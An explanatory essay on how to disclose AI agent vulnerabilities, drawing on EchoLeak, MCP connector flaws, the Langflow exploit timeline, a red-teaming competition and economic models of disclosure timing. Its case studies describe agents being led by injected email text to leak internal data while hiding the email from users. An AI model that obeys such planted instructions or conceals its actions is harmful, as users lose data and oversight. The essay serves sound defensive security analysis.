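# How to share intelligence about AI agent vulnerabilities without arming attackers

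## What AI agent vulnerabilities are and who learns of them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools to act, for example by reading mail, running code or calling other services. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that the term has no settled definition and uses one similar to this one. A vulnerability in an agent is a weakness that lets an attacker use those actions for their own purposes. Whoever discovers one has to decide whom to tell, how much and how soon, because the companies that run the agent need the information but attackers could use it too. Security teams have made this decision about ordinary software for decades, and much of their practice also applies to agents.

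The damage a flaw can do depends mostly on what the agent can access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other national cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical company that lets an agent handle purchase approvals and, for convenience, gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses gains the agent's privileges and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took those actions.

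The Frontier Model Forum also points out that an attack with little effect on an agent in a tight sandbox can leak data or alter systems if the agent has wide file access and stored passwords. An agent has what practitioners call the "lethal trifecta" if it has access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send information out. An email assistant often has all three.

### EchoLeak

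Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an AI security startup, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal a company's data through Copilot by sending an employee an email. The email contained instructions for Copilot. When Copilot used the email to answer a question from the employee, it followed the instructions and internal data went to the attacker. The employee did not have to click anything, and the attacker could keep Copilot from mentioning the email in its answer, so the victim had nothing to notice or report. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak.

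The attack is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content an agent reads so that the agent follows them. The attacker could obtain anything in the model's context at that moment. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), an account by the leader of the team that found the vulnerability, this included the whole chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the person's mailbox, files and Teams conversations. Ravia also wrote that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack.

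Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The academic case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) credits the private report and early fix with preventing harm. That is probably right, but it rests on Microsoft's statement that no customer was harmed and on the absence of any known attack. For about four months, every company using Copilot was exposed and could not know it or do anything about it, and their safety depended on nobody else finding the flaw.

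Sources disagree on whether EchoLeak was the first of its kind. Reddy and Gujral write that such attacks were largely theoretical before it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of data theft already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak was new in that the theft needed no click. Aim sells protection against this sort of attack, so it has a commercial interest in how seriously companies take the threat.

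### Software flaws and model-level flaws

A software flaw is a defect in the code around the model, such as a framework, a connector or a server, and a new version can remove it. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) collects public examples involving the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A search of the public vulnerability database for January 2025 to February 2026 returned 119 records, most of which concerned unrelated products that share the acronym. Of the 24 left after filtering, 21 were rated critical or high. In 18 cases, the cause was that the software passed on input without checking it properly, a mistake that long predates language models.

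He and colleagues suggest that the ratings are high because these connectors often hold privileged access to files and databases. They also warn that their sample of 24 records is small and includes only what someone chose to disclose. In one of their cases, Anthropic's connector for the version-control program Git let an attacker run commands on the host machine and reach files outside the permitted folder. Anthropic released version 2025.12.17, which removed both defects for anyone who installed it.

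A model-level flaw is a weakness in how the model processes its input, and a patch can usually reduce it but not remove it. Prompt injection is the main example. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text that a stranger types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by building queries that keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from everything in its input, including both the owner's instructions and a stranger's email.

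Developers can train a model to favour its owner's instructions, mark outside text as data, or run a filter that looks for attacks. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. On this view, the sensible aim is to make attacks rarer and less damaging, mainly with ordinary code that limits what the agent may do, and to keep language models out of jobs where the remaining risk is unacceptable. Such measures are called mitigations because they reduce exposure without removing the flaw.

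EchoLeak had both kinds of weakness. Ravia describes an attack chain that combined a conventional web-security bypass with prompt injection at its core. A vendor can stop such an attack by blocking any one step, so Microsoft could truthfully say that it had fixed EchoLeak while the underlying model could still treat a stranger's text as an instruction. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that a lasting fix would require either added controls or a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data.

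Later notices fit that picture. On 4 June 2026, almost exactly a year after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft published *CVE-2026-42824 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). It has the same title as EchoLeak's notice and describes essentially the same problem, an injection that lets an unauthorised attacker read information over a network. The shared title is weak evidence of a shared cause, and this may not be the old vulnerability reopened. But a similar vulnerability is what we would expect to see if vendors can close particular routes but can't fix the underlying weakness.

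The two sorts of flaw are also harder to separate in practice than on paper, because an ordinary coding error in a library can affect what the model reads and does next. In *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026) took 52 known flaws in open-source components that agents depend on and triggered each one during a complete agent task. In 51 cases the flaw had a security effect. In 32 of those the effect was still identifiable in the text that reached the model, for instance as the contents of a file the agent should never have opened. In 15 more it appeared in the tool's reply, but the surrounding software removed it or lost it in conversion before it reached the model. The researchers designed the inputs to trigger the flaws, so the results measure how far the effects travel, not how often they occur.

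### From finder to public

Three parties handle a flaw before the public hears of it. The finder discovers the flaw, the vendor makes the product, and the operator runs the product. One organisation may fill more than one of these roles. For EchoLeak, the finder was Aim, the vendor was Microsoft, and the operators were the thousands of companies using Copilot.

Agents often have more than one vendor. The Frontier Model Forum lists the model's developer, the suppliers of tools and of the software that connects the model to them, and the outside services the agent visits. It notes that an agent may inherit weaknesses from a tool that the AI developer knows nothing about. Someone who finds a flaw may therefore have to work out whose it is before reporting it.

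A finder usually starts by building an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. An exploit made only to show that the flaw is real is called a proof of concept, and Aim had one in January 2025. The finder can then publish everything at once, whether or not a fix exists (full disclosure), or tell the vendor first and publish after a fix or an agreed deadline (coordinated disclosure). People in the field have argued for decades over which is better and how long a vendor should get to fix a flaw.

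Aim chose to coordinate with Microsoft and held its research back until the repair was complete. Gruss said that five months was "on the (very) high side", and that it took that long partly because the right Microsoft teams had to be found and taught about such a new flaw. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems around the flaw in May.

The vendor's next job is to publish an advisory, a notice that tells users about the flaw and what to do about it. A CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public identifier for one vulnerability, which scanners and security teams use to track it. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules* describe the CVE scheme as a voluntary, international effort whose identifiers let different parties be confident they are discussing the same vulnerability. Microsoft is one of the organisations that may issue CVEs for their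 own products. The official record for EchoLeak, as reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), shows that Microsoft reserved the number on 9 April 2025 and published the entry on 11 June, 63 days later.

A few years earlier, EchoLeak might not have had a CVE entry. Cloud companies used to disclose flaws in their own services only when customers had to act, reasoning that customers with nothing to install didn't need to know. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) ended that practice for the company's critical flaws. It cited new CVE rules that encourage an identifier if a flaw either could do significant harm or requires outsiders to act. CVE records for these cloud flaws, including EchoLeak's, carry a tag marking the product as an exclusively hosted service. Another Copilot notice, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, tells customers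 that they don't need to do anything.

An operator learns little from the entry. It has a one-sentence description, a link to the finders' write-up and two severity scores out of ten: 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft judged that the damage spread beyond the faulty component and that an attacker could alter some data as well as read it, but the database's analysts accepted neither point. A company that handles critical flaws first would have treated EchoLeak differently depending on which score it used.

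Operators and the public learned of EchoLeak on the same morning. Fortune published its story at 8:00 a.m. Eastern time, about eighty minutes before the CVE record appeared. This order did no harm because the fix was already in place.

The sequence is riskier for software that operators run themselves. In the process model of CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled such reports since 1988, the public learns of the flaw and its remedy before operators apply the remedy to their systems. Some operators hear earlier, through industry bodies known as ISACs (Information Sharing and Analysis Centers) or under an embargo, but most read the notice when everyone else does.

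### The dilemma

Operators need vulnerability notices to protect their systems, but attackers read them too. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* warns that knowledge of a vulnerability can increase an adversary's advantage if those running the product have no way to remedy it. The risk depends on the flaw. The vendor of a hosted service such as Copilot can fix a flaw before announcing it, so the notice gives attackers little to use against that service. The notice for the Git connector listed the version operators should install, which also showed attackers that everyone running an older version was vulnerable.

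A model-level flaw is harder to disclose safely, because the information never becomes harmless. Aim published its research partly in the hope that other vendors with similar weaknesses "will wake up", as Gruss put it, and Ravia states that other agents may be open to the same kind of attack. Attackers can read that warning too. Aim could not have warned each affected company privately, because nobody had a list of them.

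The flaws described so far are in agents. AI systems also find flaws in other software, such as browsers and operating systems, but those are ordinary software flaws. They matter here because the same people at a vendor read reports, assign CVEs and write advisories for agents and for everything else, and the same operators' staff install the fixes. A report about an agent therefore joins a long queue, and more reports of flaws found by AI make it longer. GCVE's scorecard for Microsoft covers 4,921 CVE records over 180 days, or about 27 a day, and does not separate out those that AI found. By comparison, He and colleagues counted 24 connector flaws across all vendors over fourteen months, although they covered only one protocol.

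The Frontier Model Forum treats attackers' use of AI as a separate subject from the security of agents. Published reporting tends to cover the former at the expense of the latter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners found that industry reports concentrate on the misuse of AI platforms, while existing catalogues of attacks concentrate on language models in general. Some ways of attacking agents may therefore appear in neither.

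## What each piece of information gives defenders and attackers

A vendor warning its users about a flaw can state only that the flaw exists, or it can add the affected versions, a mitigation, a detection rule, the root cause and a working exploit. These are listed roughly in order of how much they help an attacker, from least to most, and defenders have a different use for each.

### From a bare warning to a working exploit

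An operator who knows only that a flaw exists can question the vendor, take the product off the internet, or have staff ready for when the fix arrives. An attacker with the same information learns that the product is worth searching for flaws. The value of such a warning depends on what operators already know. A notice that an email assistant may be vulnerable to prompt injection adds little, because security teams already assume this.

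Operators can use the list of affected versions to check whether the warning applies to them. Scanners do this automatically by comparing installed software with the version numbers in CVE records. Attackers can use the same numbers to pick targets if a server's version is visible to outsiders. If the code is open source, they can also compare the last vulnerable version with the first fixed one to see what changed.

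A mitigation protects operators who can't yet install a fix, either because none exists or because they need time to test it. It also hints at where the flaw is, and how much it reveals depends on its wording. *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), from the cloud security company Sysdig, recommended several mitigations for a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents. One was to put Langflow behind a firewall or a login. That advice applies to almost any server flaw, so it reveals nothing about this one. Another was to switch off one named feature, which keeps the rest of Langflow reachable but shows an attacker what to study. In this case, though, the advisory had already named the feature.

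A detection rule lets an operator catch an attack in progress and, if old logs survive, find out whether one has already happened. Attackers can learn what an exploit looks like from a rule that matches it, but they learn much less from a rule that matches what intruders do once they are inside. Sysdig's existing rules covered the Langflow attackers' behaviour, such as reading password files and sending data to suspicious servers, and would have done so whichever flaw had let them in.

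Attackers can still study a rule to learn how to avoid it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use "transferability" for the way people can turn defensive knowledge into a better attack. Their example is Grover, a program that wrote fake news articles and could also detect them. Its developers found that the articles that got through after the detector filtered Grover's output were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make such a detector freely available.

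The root cause is the mistake that produced the flaw. Other developers can look for the same mistake in their own code, which matters for agents because the same mistake recurs, as He and colleagues found with connectors. Operators can use the root cause to judge whether their own set-up is exposed. A skilled attacker who knows it needs much less work to write an exploit.

A finished exploit leaves an attacker almost nothing to do. Defenders can also use it to reproduce the flaw, write detection rules, and test whether a new version fixes the problem. Anyone can run that last test, but most of these uses are for specialists at vendors and security companies, and the finder could give them the exploit privately.

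The order is approximate, because a mitigation that names the faulty function may help an attacker more than a general description of the root cause.

### Two accounts of when disclosure helps

In 2004, the legal scholar Peter Swire proposed a general model for assessing disclosures. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a synopsis of his article, he started from two contradictory slogans, "there is no security through obscurity" among programmers and "loose lips sink ships" among soldiers. He proposed judging any disclosure by how much it helps attackers and how much it improves the defence.

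Rating the benefit to defenders and the benefit to attackers as high or low gives four cases. Swire called them the Open Source paradigm, when disclosure mainly helps defenders; the Military paradigm, when it mainly helps attackers; Information Sharing, when it helps both a lot; and the Public Domain, when it helps neither much. Language models' vulnerability to prompt injection is now in the Public Domain in this sense. Most notices about a particular agent fall under Information Sharing, which is the hard case.

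Swire thought that soldiers and programmers disagree about secrecy because their attackers get different numbers of attempts. A minefield's location is worth keeping secret because the enemy may discover it only by walking into it. An attacker can easily probe a copy of mass-market software again and again and learn from each attempt, so secrets about it don't last. Swire also concluded that disclosure does more good when a product has many outside users, when nobody can inform the friendly ones without informing the rest, and when nobody can order them to install a fix. All of these conditions hold for a connector that thousands of strangers download, but not for EchoLeak, which Microsoft could fix on its own servers.

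The model ranks its factors as high or low instead of giving them numbers. For this reason, Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls it only "semi-mathematical", though it praises the paper as great. In *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, Byrden (2004) objected to treating disclosure as a single choice, since people who favour disclosure don't want to disclose everything. His objection is a good reason to judge each piece of information separately, because a mitigation may mostly help defenders while the exploit for the same flaw mostly helps attackers.

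Shevlane and Dafoe divide Swire's two questions into smaller ones. On the attackers' side, they ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether they could understand and apply it, and whether it is enough by itself to carry out an attack. On the defenders' side, they ask whether defenders already had it, how many people would work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing ready-made exploit code widens the zone to include people with very little expertise. Publishing a root cause without code mostly helps people with intermediate skill.

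Their framework explains why publishing software flaws is often good for security. Patches are usually quick to write, remove the flaw completely and spread over the internet. Other fields have no such remedy. In 2003 a researcher from a computer security background published a way to derive a building's master key from any of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, which was expensive and meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

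Shevlane and Dafoe, who were considering fake text and cloned voices, tentatively concluded that publication helps security less in AI research than in computer security. AI agents have flaws of both kinds. A software flaw in a connector can usually be patched like any other software flaw, but prompt injection is closer to the master-key weakness in mechanical locks, which is hard to fix after it is published.

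### A test for each piece

Much of this reduces to one inequality. Publish a piece of information if

D > (1 − r)A

where D is the harm that defenders avert with it, A is the harm it would let attackers do, and r is the share of attackers who know it already or would soon find it. Publication gives those attackers nothing new, so the test counts only the remaining share, 1 − r.

Suppose a vendor is deciding what to publish about a flaw in a connector that many companies run. The figures in this table, in millions of pounds, are invented.

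| Piece and moment | D | A | r | (1 − r)A | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation, before most operators have the fix | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Exploit, at the same moment | 0.5 | 6 | 0.1 | 5.4 | No |
| Exploit, once it circulates among attackers | 0.5 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Exploit, once most operators have the fix | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.36 | Yes |

The mitigation passes easily, because many operators can act on it and it gives attackers only a hint. The exploit fails at first. Setting the two sides equal gives a break-even point of r = 1 − D/A, so r would have to rise above about 92% here for the exploit to pass. Once the exploit circulates widely, withholding it mainly handicaps defenders. In the last row, r is back at 0.1 and publication still passes because few vulnerable targets remain, so the answer depends heavily on how fast operators install fixes.

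In the inequality, D and A should include only what a piece adds to the information already available, so an exploit is worth less to both sides once a detailed root cause is public. D also excludes anything defenders would have worked out for themselves. The share r should reflect all attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against looking only at the most capable ones, such as governments, who may well already know the information when many weaker groups do not.

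They also reject the argument that a researcher may as well publish because another researcher soon will. If everyone reasoned that way, everything would be published. They suggest that researchers instead make the decision they would want the whole field to make. On that view, r should include what attackers find themselves or pass to each other, but not what other researchers might publish.

Nobody can measure D or A precisely for a real flaw, but people can use the test to find where they disagree. A vendor and a finder who argue about publishing an exploit may agree about the damage and differ only over r, and there is some evidence on r.

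### How often two people find the same flaw

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) measured something close to r, the rate at which a second party independently finds a flaw that someone has already found. In *Taking Stock*, they counted how many of more than 2,600 recorded vulnerabilities had been disclosed by two different parties. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, though the Android records covered only 2016 and 2017. Earlier estimates had ranged from 1% to 9%.

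These figures come from the paper's October 2017 revision. The first version, in July, gave rates for Chrome and Firefox that were about three points higher. Herr and colleagues had relied on labels in Chrome's bug database that marked some reports as duplicates. Many of those reports came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting twice, so the team checked the records by hand and corrected the rates.

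Lillian Ablon and Timothy Bogart of the RAND Corporation reached a lower number in the same year. They studied more than 200 zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, and estimated a 5.7% chance each year that someone else would find and disclose a given one, CyberScoop reported. If that rate were steady, the chance over three months would be about 1.4%. Herr and colleagues, however, found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first disclosure.

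The studies differ partly because they looked at different flaws. People who hoard zero-days presumably keep the ones that others are unlikely to find, while the browser records include any flaw that was reported. Finders also tend to search in the same places at the same time. The Heartbleed flaw, in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for three years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm independently found it within days of each other.

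Neither number measures r directly. Both may be too low, because they leave out people who found a flaw and kept quiet, as an attacker would. They may also be too high, because one more person finding a flaw doesn't mean that a large share of attackers know about it. Taken at face value, they put r between about 6% and 22%, which reduces the harm from publishing an exploit by less than a quarter. "Attackers probably know already" is therefore a weak argument for publishing an exploit for a flaw that nobody has announced. This also weakens part of Shevlane and Dafoe's case for publishing software flaws, the claim that attackers are likely to find them anyway. The stronger part is that software flaws can be patched.

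Both studies date from 2017, before AI systems could search code for flaws as they do now. If many people run similar models over the same code, they should find the same flaws more often, and r would rise. The 2017 figures can't show whether this prediction is right, but a vendor can allow for it by running the test with a much higher r. In the invented example, r could rise from 10% to 90% without changing the decision to hold back the exploit.

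Once a notice shows them where to look, attackers who would never have found a flaw on their own may write an exploit within a day. The Langflow flaw is a useful case because its timeline is well documented.

### Langflow, March 2026

Security researcher Aviral Srivastava reported the flaw on 26 February 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026). Anyone who could reach a vulnerable Langflow server could run their own code on it without logging in. These servers usually hold keys to AI services, cloud accounts and databases, so an attacker who takes over one may gain access to those too.

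The advisory appeared on GitHub at 20:05 UTC on 17 March. Within hours, Sysdig put vulnerable decoy servers on the internet to see who would attack them. The first attempt came at 16:04 the next day, 20 hours after the advisory. By 20:55 an attacker was copying the secrets stored on a server.

Over 48 hours Sysdig recorded attacks from six addresses. Four of them sent identical requests and probably belonged to one operator. The other two sent their stolen data to the same machine, so there may have been only two attackers. Sysdig set up the decoys after the advisory, so it can't tell from them whether anyone used the flaw earlier or reached real servers sooner. Sysdig also sells the kind of monitoring it recommends. Still, the times come from its own logs, and 20 hours is far less than the roughly 20 days it gives as the median time organisations take to install a patch.

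Attackers had the root cause and a working exploit from the first evening, because the advisory included both. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), a copy of the advisory in an open database of flaws in open-source software, was last modified eleven minutes after publication. It contains the affected versions, the faulty code, an account of how an attacker's input reaches that code, and a complete proof of concept ready to copy. Sysdig's researchers wrote that no public proof of concept existed at the time and that attackers had built their exploits from the advisory's description, but this is correct only for exploit code separate from the advisory.

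Langflow is therefore poor evidence that a bare description is enough for attackers. Sysdig thinks it was enough to know where the flaw was and how the attacker's code got in. That is plausible, since the attack took a single request. At least one attacker had also written a private template for a common scanning tool, so they were adapting the material, not just pasting it. But the page that gave those two details also included the exploit, so the case doesn't show how long attackers would have needed without it.

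Operators could not tell which version was safe. The public advisory gave 1.8.1 as the last affected version, which implied that 1.8.2 was fixed. The release notes for 1.8.2 mentioned a fix, and the US National Vulnerability Database also listed 1.8.2 as fixed. But the maintainers' own advisory gave the fixed version as 1.9.0, which they had not yet released, and The Hacker News reported that a development build, 1.9.0.dev8, had the fix. At some users' request, the project packaged 1.8.2 in another format so that they could move to it.

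Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), of the software company JFrog, showed in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* that 1.8.2 was vulnerable by running the published proof of concept successfully against both forms in which people install it. The maintainers confirmed that the fix was in 1.9.0, the first stable version to include it, which Langflow (2026) announced on 13 April. Engelberg and Ouzan advised users to switch to a development build in the meantime, having found that 1.9.0.dev18 stopped the exploit. NVD's corrected entry, *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), lists every version up to 1.8.2 as vulnerable, along with development builds up to 1.9.0.dev11, which includes dev8.

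A complete exploit was public for nearly four weeks before a stable fix existed. On 25 March the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies until 8 April, five days before the stable release, to deal with it. An agency that wanted a stable version could comply only by applying mitigations or giving up Langflow. Bad version data also persisted after the release, as in a copy of GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) generated on 17 May, which still lists no solution.

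The confusion hurt only defenders, because an attacker with a working exploit can just try it without a version list. The published exploit helped defenders when Engelberg and Ouzan used it to show that 1.8.2 was unsafe, but they could have done that with a private copy. The test supported publishing the affected versions and a mitigation on 17 March, provided they were accurate, but not the exploit.

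Attackers don't always move this fast. *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), by CrowdSec, a security company that tracks attacks, describes another Langflow flaw, which exposed the key that signs users' login tokens. The advisory included a one-line proof of concept, and a public template for the same scanning tool followed on 13 July. CrowdSec began watching for attacks on 3 August and saw none until the 19th. By the end of the month, attempts had come from 275 addresses. A fixed version already existed in this case, which may have made the flaw less attractive, and CrowdSec would have missed any attacks before 3 August.

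### When one example works against many products

The Langflow exploit worked only against Langflow. For a model-level flaw, A has to cover every product whose model would respond to the same text, so it is crucial to know how well an attack transfers from one model to another.

In the largest public test, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a competition in which almost 2,000 people tried to make agents break their own rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, with simulated tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about once in 29 tries. Attacks that used hidden instructions, as in EchoLeak, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat.

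The organisers then took attacks that had beaten one model and tried them on all the others. Those that had worked against the more resistant models tended to work against the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. The organisers also ran 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the settings after one attempt, and most broke them in nearly all the settings after ten. The two new models did no better.

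These attacks were a selection of the strongest. The organisers found that most successful attacks suited only one model and goal, but a sizeable minority were far more general. One template, with only the harmful request swapped, worked for between 45% and 58% of the goals on three Google models and for 33% on models from Cohere and Meta. The template was a chat message and not hidden text, so it shows how well a wording can transfer between models but not how often an injected email would succeed. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Later ones may well resist these attacks, but the competition gives no reason to assume so, because resistance had little to do with how capable a model was.

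For the test, wide transfer makes A large, and D is smaller than for a software flaw because the vendor has no patch to issue. Working attacks seem plentiful, given 62,000 successes in a month, so one more published example helps attackers less than it would if such attacks were rare. But the participants had prize money, immediate feedback and permission to fail dozens of times, while an attacker who sends a suspicious email to a real company may get few chances. Someone without the skill to write a general template, or the patience to find one by trial, would still gain a good deal from reading one.

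Publishing a general description of the method gives attackers little help, because many already know how prompt injection works, so r is high. The organisers outlined the common strategies, printed shortened examples, and planned to run the benchmark as a private leaderboard, partly to prevent misuse. A vendor can design mitigations from the outline, but it needs the full text of the attacks to check whether its own product resists them.

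## When to publish: full and coordinated disclosure

The inequality D > (1 − r)A applies to publication at a given moment and assumes the date of the fix is already set. But how fast a vendor works depends partly on when it expects the details to be published. A finder who promises to stay silent for as long as the vendor wants may wait longer for a fix than one who sets a publication date, and much of the argument between full and coordinated disclosure is about this effect.

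### The case for publishing at once

In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that flaws hurt a software company's customers much more than the company itself. The company therefore treats a flaw as a public-relations problem, and customers who want a fix have to make that problem worse. He recalled that companies used to ignore private reports and sometimes threatened the researchers with legal action. When researchers announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, companies called it theoretical and fixed it only after the complete details were published.

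Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had a similar experience. For more than a decade, its researchers let vendors decide when to publish. Many fixes took over six months, and vendors never fixed some of the flaws.

Advocates of full disclosure also hold that users have a right to know. An operator who learns of an unpatched flaw can switch the product off or knowingly accept the risk. Companies using Copilot in early 2025 could not make that choice while Microsoft worked on a fix for EchoLeak. Secrecy would do users little harm if only the finder and the vendor knew of a flaw, but Project Zero's researchers see growing evidence that attackers find or buy many of the flaws the team reports.

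### The case for a fix first

Scott Culp, then manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, argued the opposite in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). Several worms, including Code Red and Nimda, had just spread through flaws whose details researchers had published. Culp objected to publishing step-by-step instructions for attacks. He argued that an administrator can protect a system without knowing how an attack works, just as people can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache.

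A patch has to work, though, and Engelberg and Ouzan used the exploit to show that Langflow 1.8.2 didn't fix the flaw. Project Zero adds that attackers soon work out a flaw by analyzing its patch, while few defenders have the resources to do the same. If so, withholding details long after a fix mostly handicaps defenders.

Culp's argument is stronger when no fix exists. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC accepts that announcing a flaw nobody is exploiting may not serve public safety. But it still publishes after 45 days whether or not a patch exists, because when no responsible body publishes, researchers often feel they have to go public themselves to make the vendor act, and their disclosures often include working exploits.

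Project Zero goes further and argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because its reports usually cover only one of the flaws an attack needs, and anyone able to exploit the rest could find another. This is plausible for browsers and phones, which take several flaws to break into, but less so for agents. Project Zero notes that attackers who reuse public flaws prefer design and logic errors, which need little further work. The Langflow attack needed one request, and most of the connector flaws that He and colleagues collected came from unchecked input, which is often easy to exploit.

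Governments now back coordinated disclosure. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, advises suppliers to publish a policy on how researchers should report flaws. The current dispute is mostly about who sets the publication date and how far away it should be.

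### Why a deadline speeds up the patch

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, analysed disclosure timing as a two-player game. A planner such as CERT/CC decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor, knowing the disclosure date, decides when to release a patch.

A quick patch costs the vendor more than a slow one, because its engineers have to drop other work. Until the flaw is patched, attackers who know of it harm users, but the vendor bears only part of that harm, for example through lost sales. The vendor therefore patches later than would be best for everyone together.

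Publication raises users' losses, because every attacker can now learn of the flaw. The vendor's share rises too, which gives it a reason to finish before the date. The planner can therefore bring the patch forward by choosing an earlier date, and sometimes the patch arrives exactly on it. In simplified notation, the vendor chooses a patch day t to minimise

C(t) + λL(t, T)

where C is the cost of patching by day t, L is users' losses, T is the publication date, and λ is the share of the losses that the vendor bears. The planner chooses T to minimise C(t) + L(t, T), which counts the losses in full.

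As an invented example, suppose a patch finished in t days costs £16 million divided by t. Users lose £10,000 a day while the flaw is secret and £160,000 a day while it is public and unpatched. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses.

| Publication date | Patch arrives | Cost of patch (£m) | Users' losses (£m) | Total (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 80 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Day 40 | Day 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
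| Day 20 | Day 20 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Day 10 | Day 20 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Users lose £10,000 a day until the flaw is patched, and the vendor bears £2,500 of that. With no deadline, the vendor patches on day 80, when waiting another day would save it less than £2,500. Counting the full £10,000, the best day to patch is day 40, so a 40-day deadline is best. A 10-day deadline is much worse than none, because the vendor still takes until day 20 to patch and attackers have ten days to exploit a public flaw.

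The best deadline is shorter when attackers are more likely to find the flaw themselves. If the daily loss under secrecy rose from £10,000 to £40,000, the best deadline in this example would be day 20. Cheaper patches also shorten it. Workarounds do too, according to Arora, Telang and Xu, because users who know about the flaw can protect themselves, although those who can't use the workaround may end up worse off.

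The deadline should be longer when a patch is hard to write, or when the vendor bears very little of the loss, because such a vendor would miss an early deadline and leave users exposed. Vendors often ask for more time to write a better patch, but Arora, Telang and Xu found that keeping a vulnerability secret for longer doesn't always improve the patch.

### Evidence on patches and attacks

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010) tested whether disclosure makes vendors release patches faster. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a site that published flaws, and estimated the chance that a vendor would release a patch at any moment if it hadn't yet. Disclosure raised that chance nearly two and a half times. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source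 ones. Vendors responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC had disclosed the flaw, so a deadline's effect may depend on who sets it.

This was an observational study, and people may have chosen to publish flaws that vendors were more likely to patch soon anyway. The estimate also covers flaws that were already public, while in the model a vendor hurries to avoid publication. Project Zero's record is closer to the model. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of its 1,927 closed reports within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day extension, leaving 60 that it published without a patch. One vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years. But the record has no comparison group, and Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for those other flaws.

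Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra (2013), in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, studied how disclosure affects attacks, using security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. They found that attacks spread sooner after immediate disclosure and reached slightly more targets, while the total number of attacks fell slightly. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws under full disclosure with flaws under limited disclosure. Full disclosure again brought faster and wider attacks, and a higher risk of a first attack after the report. The total volume did not change, but attacks came earlier in a flaw's life.

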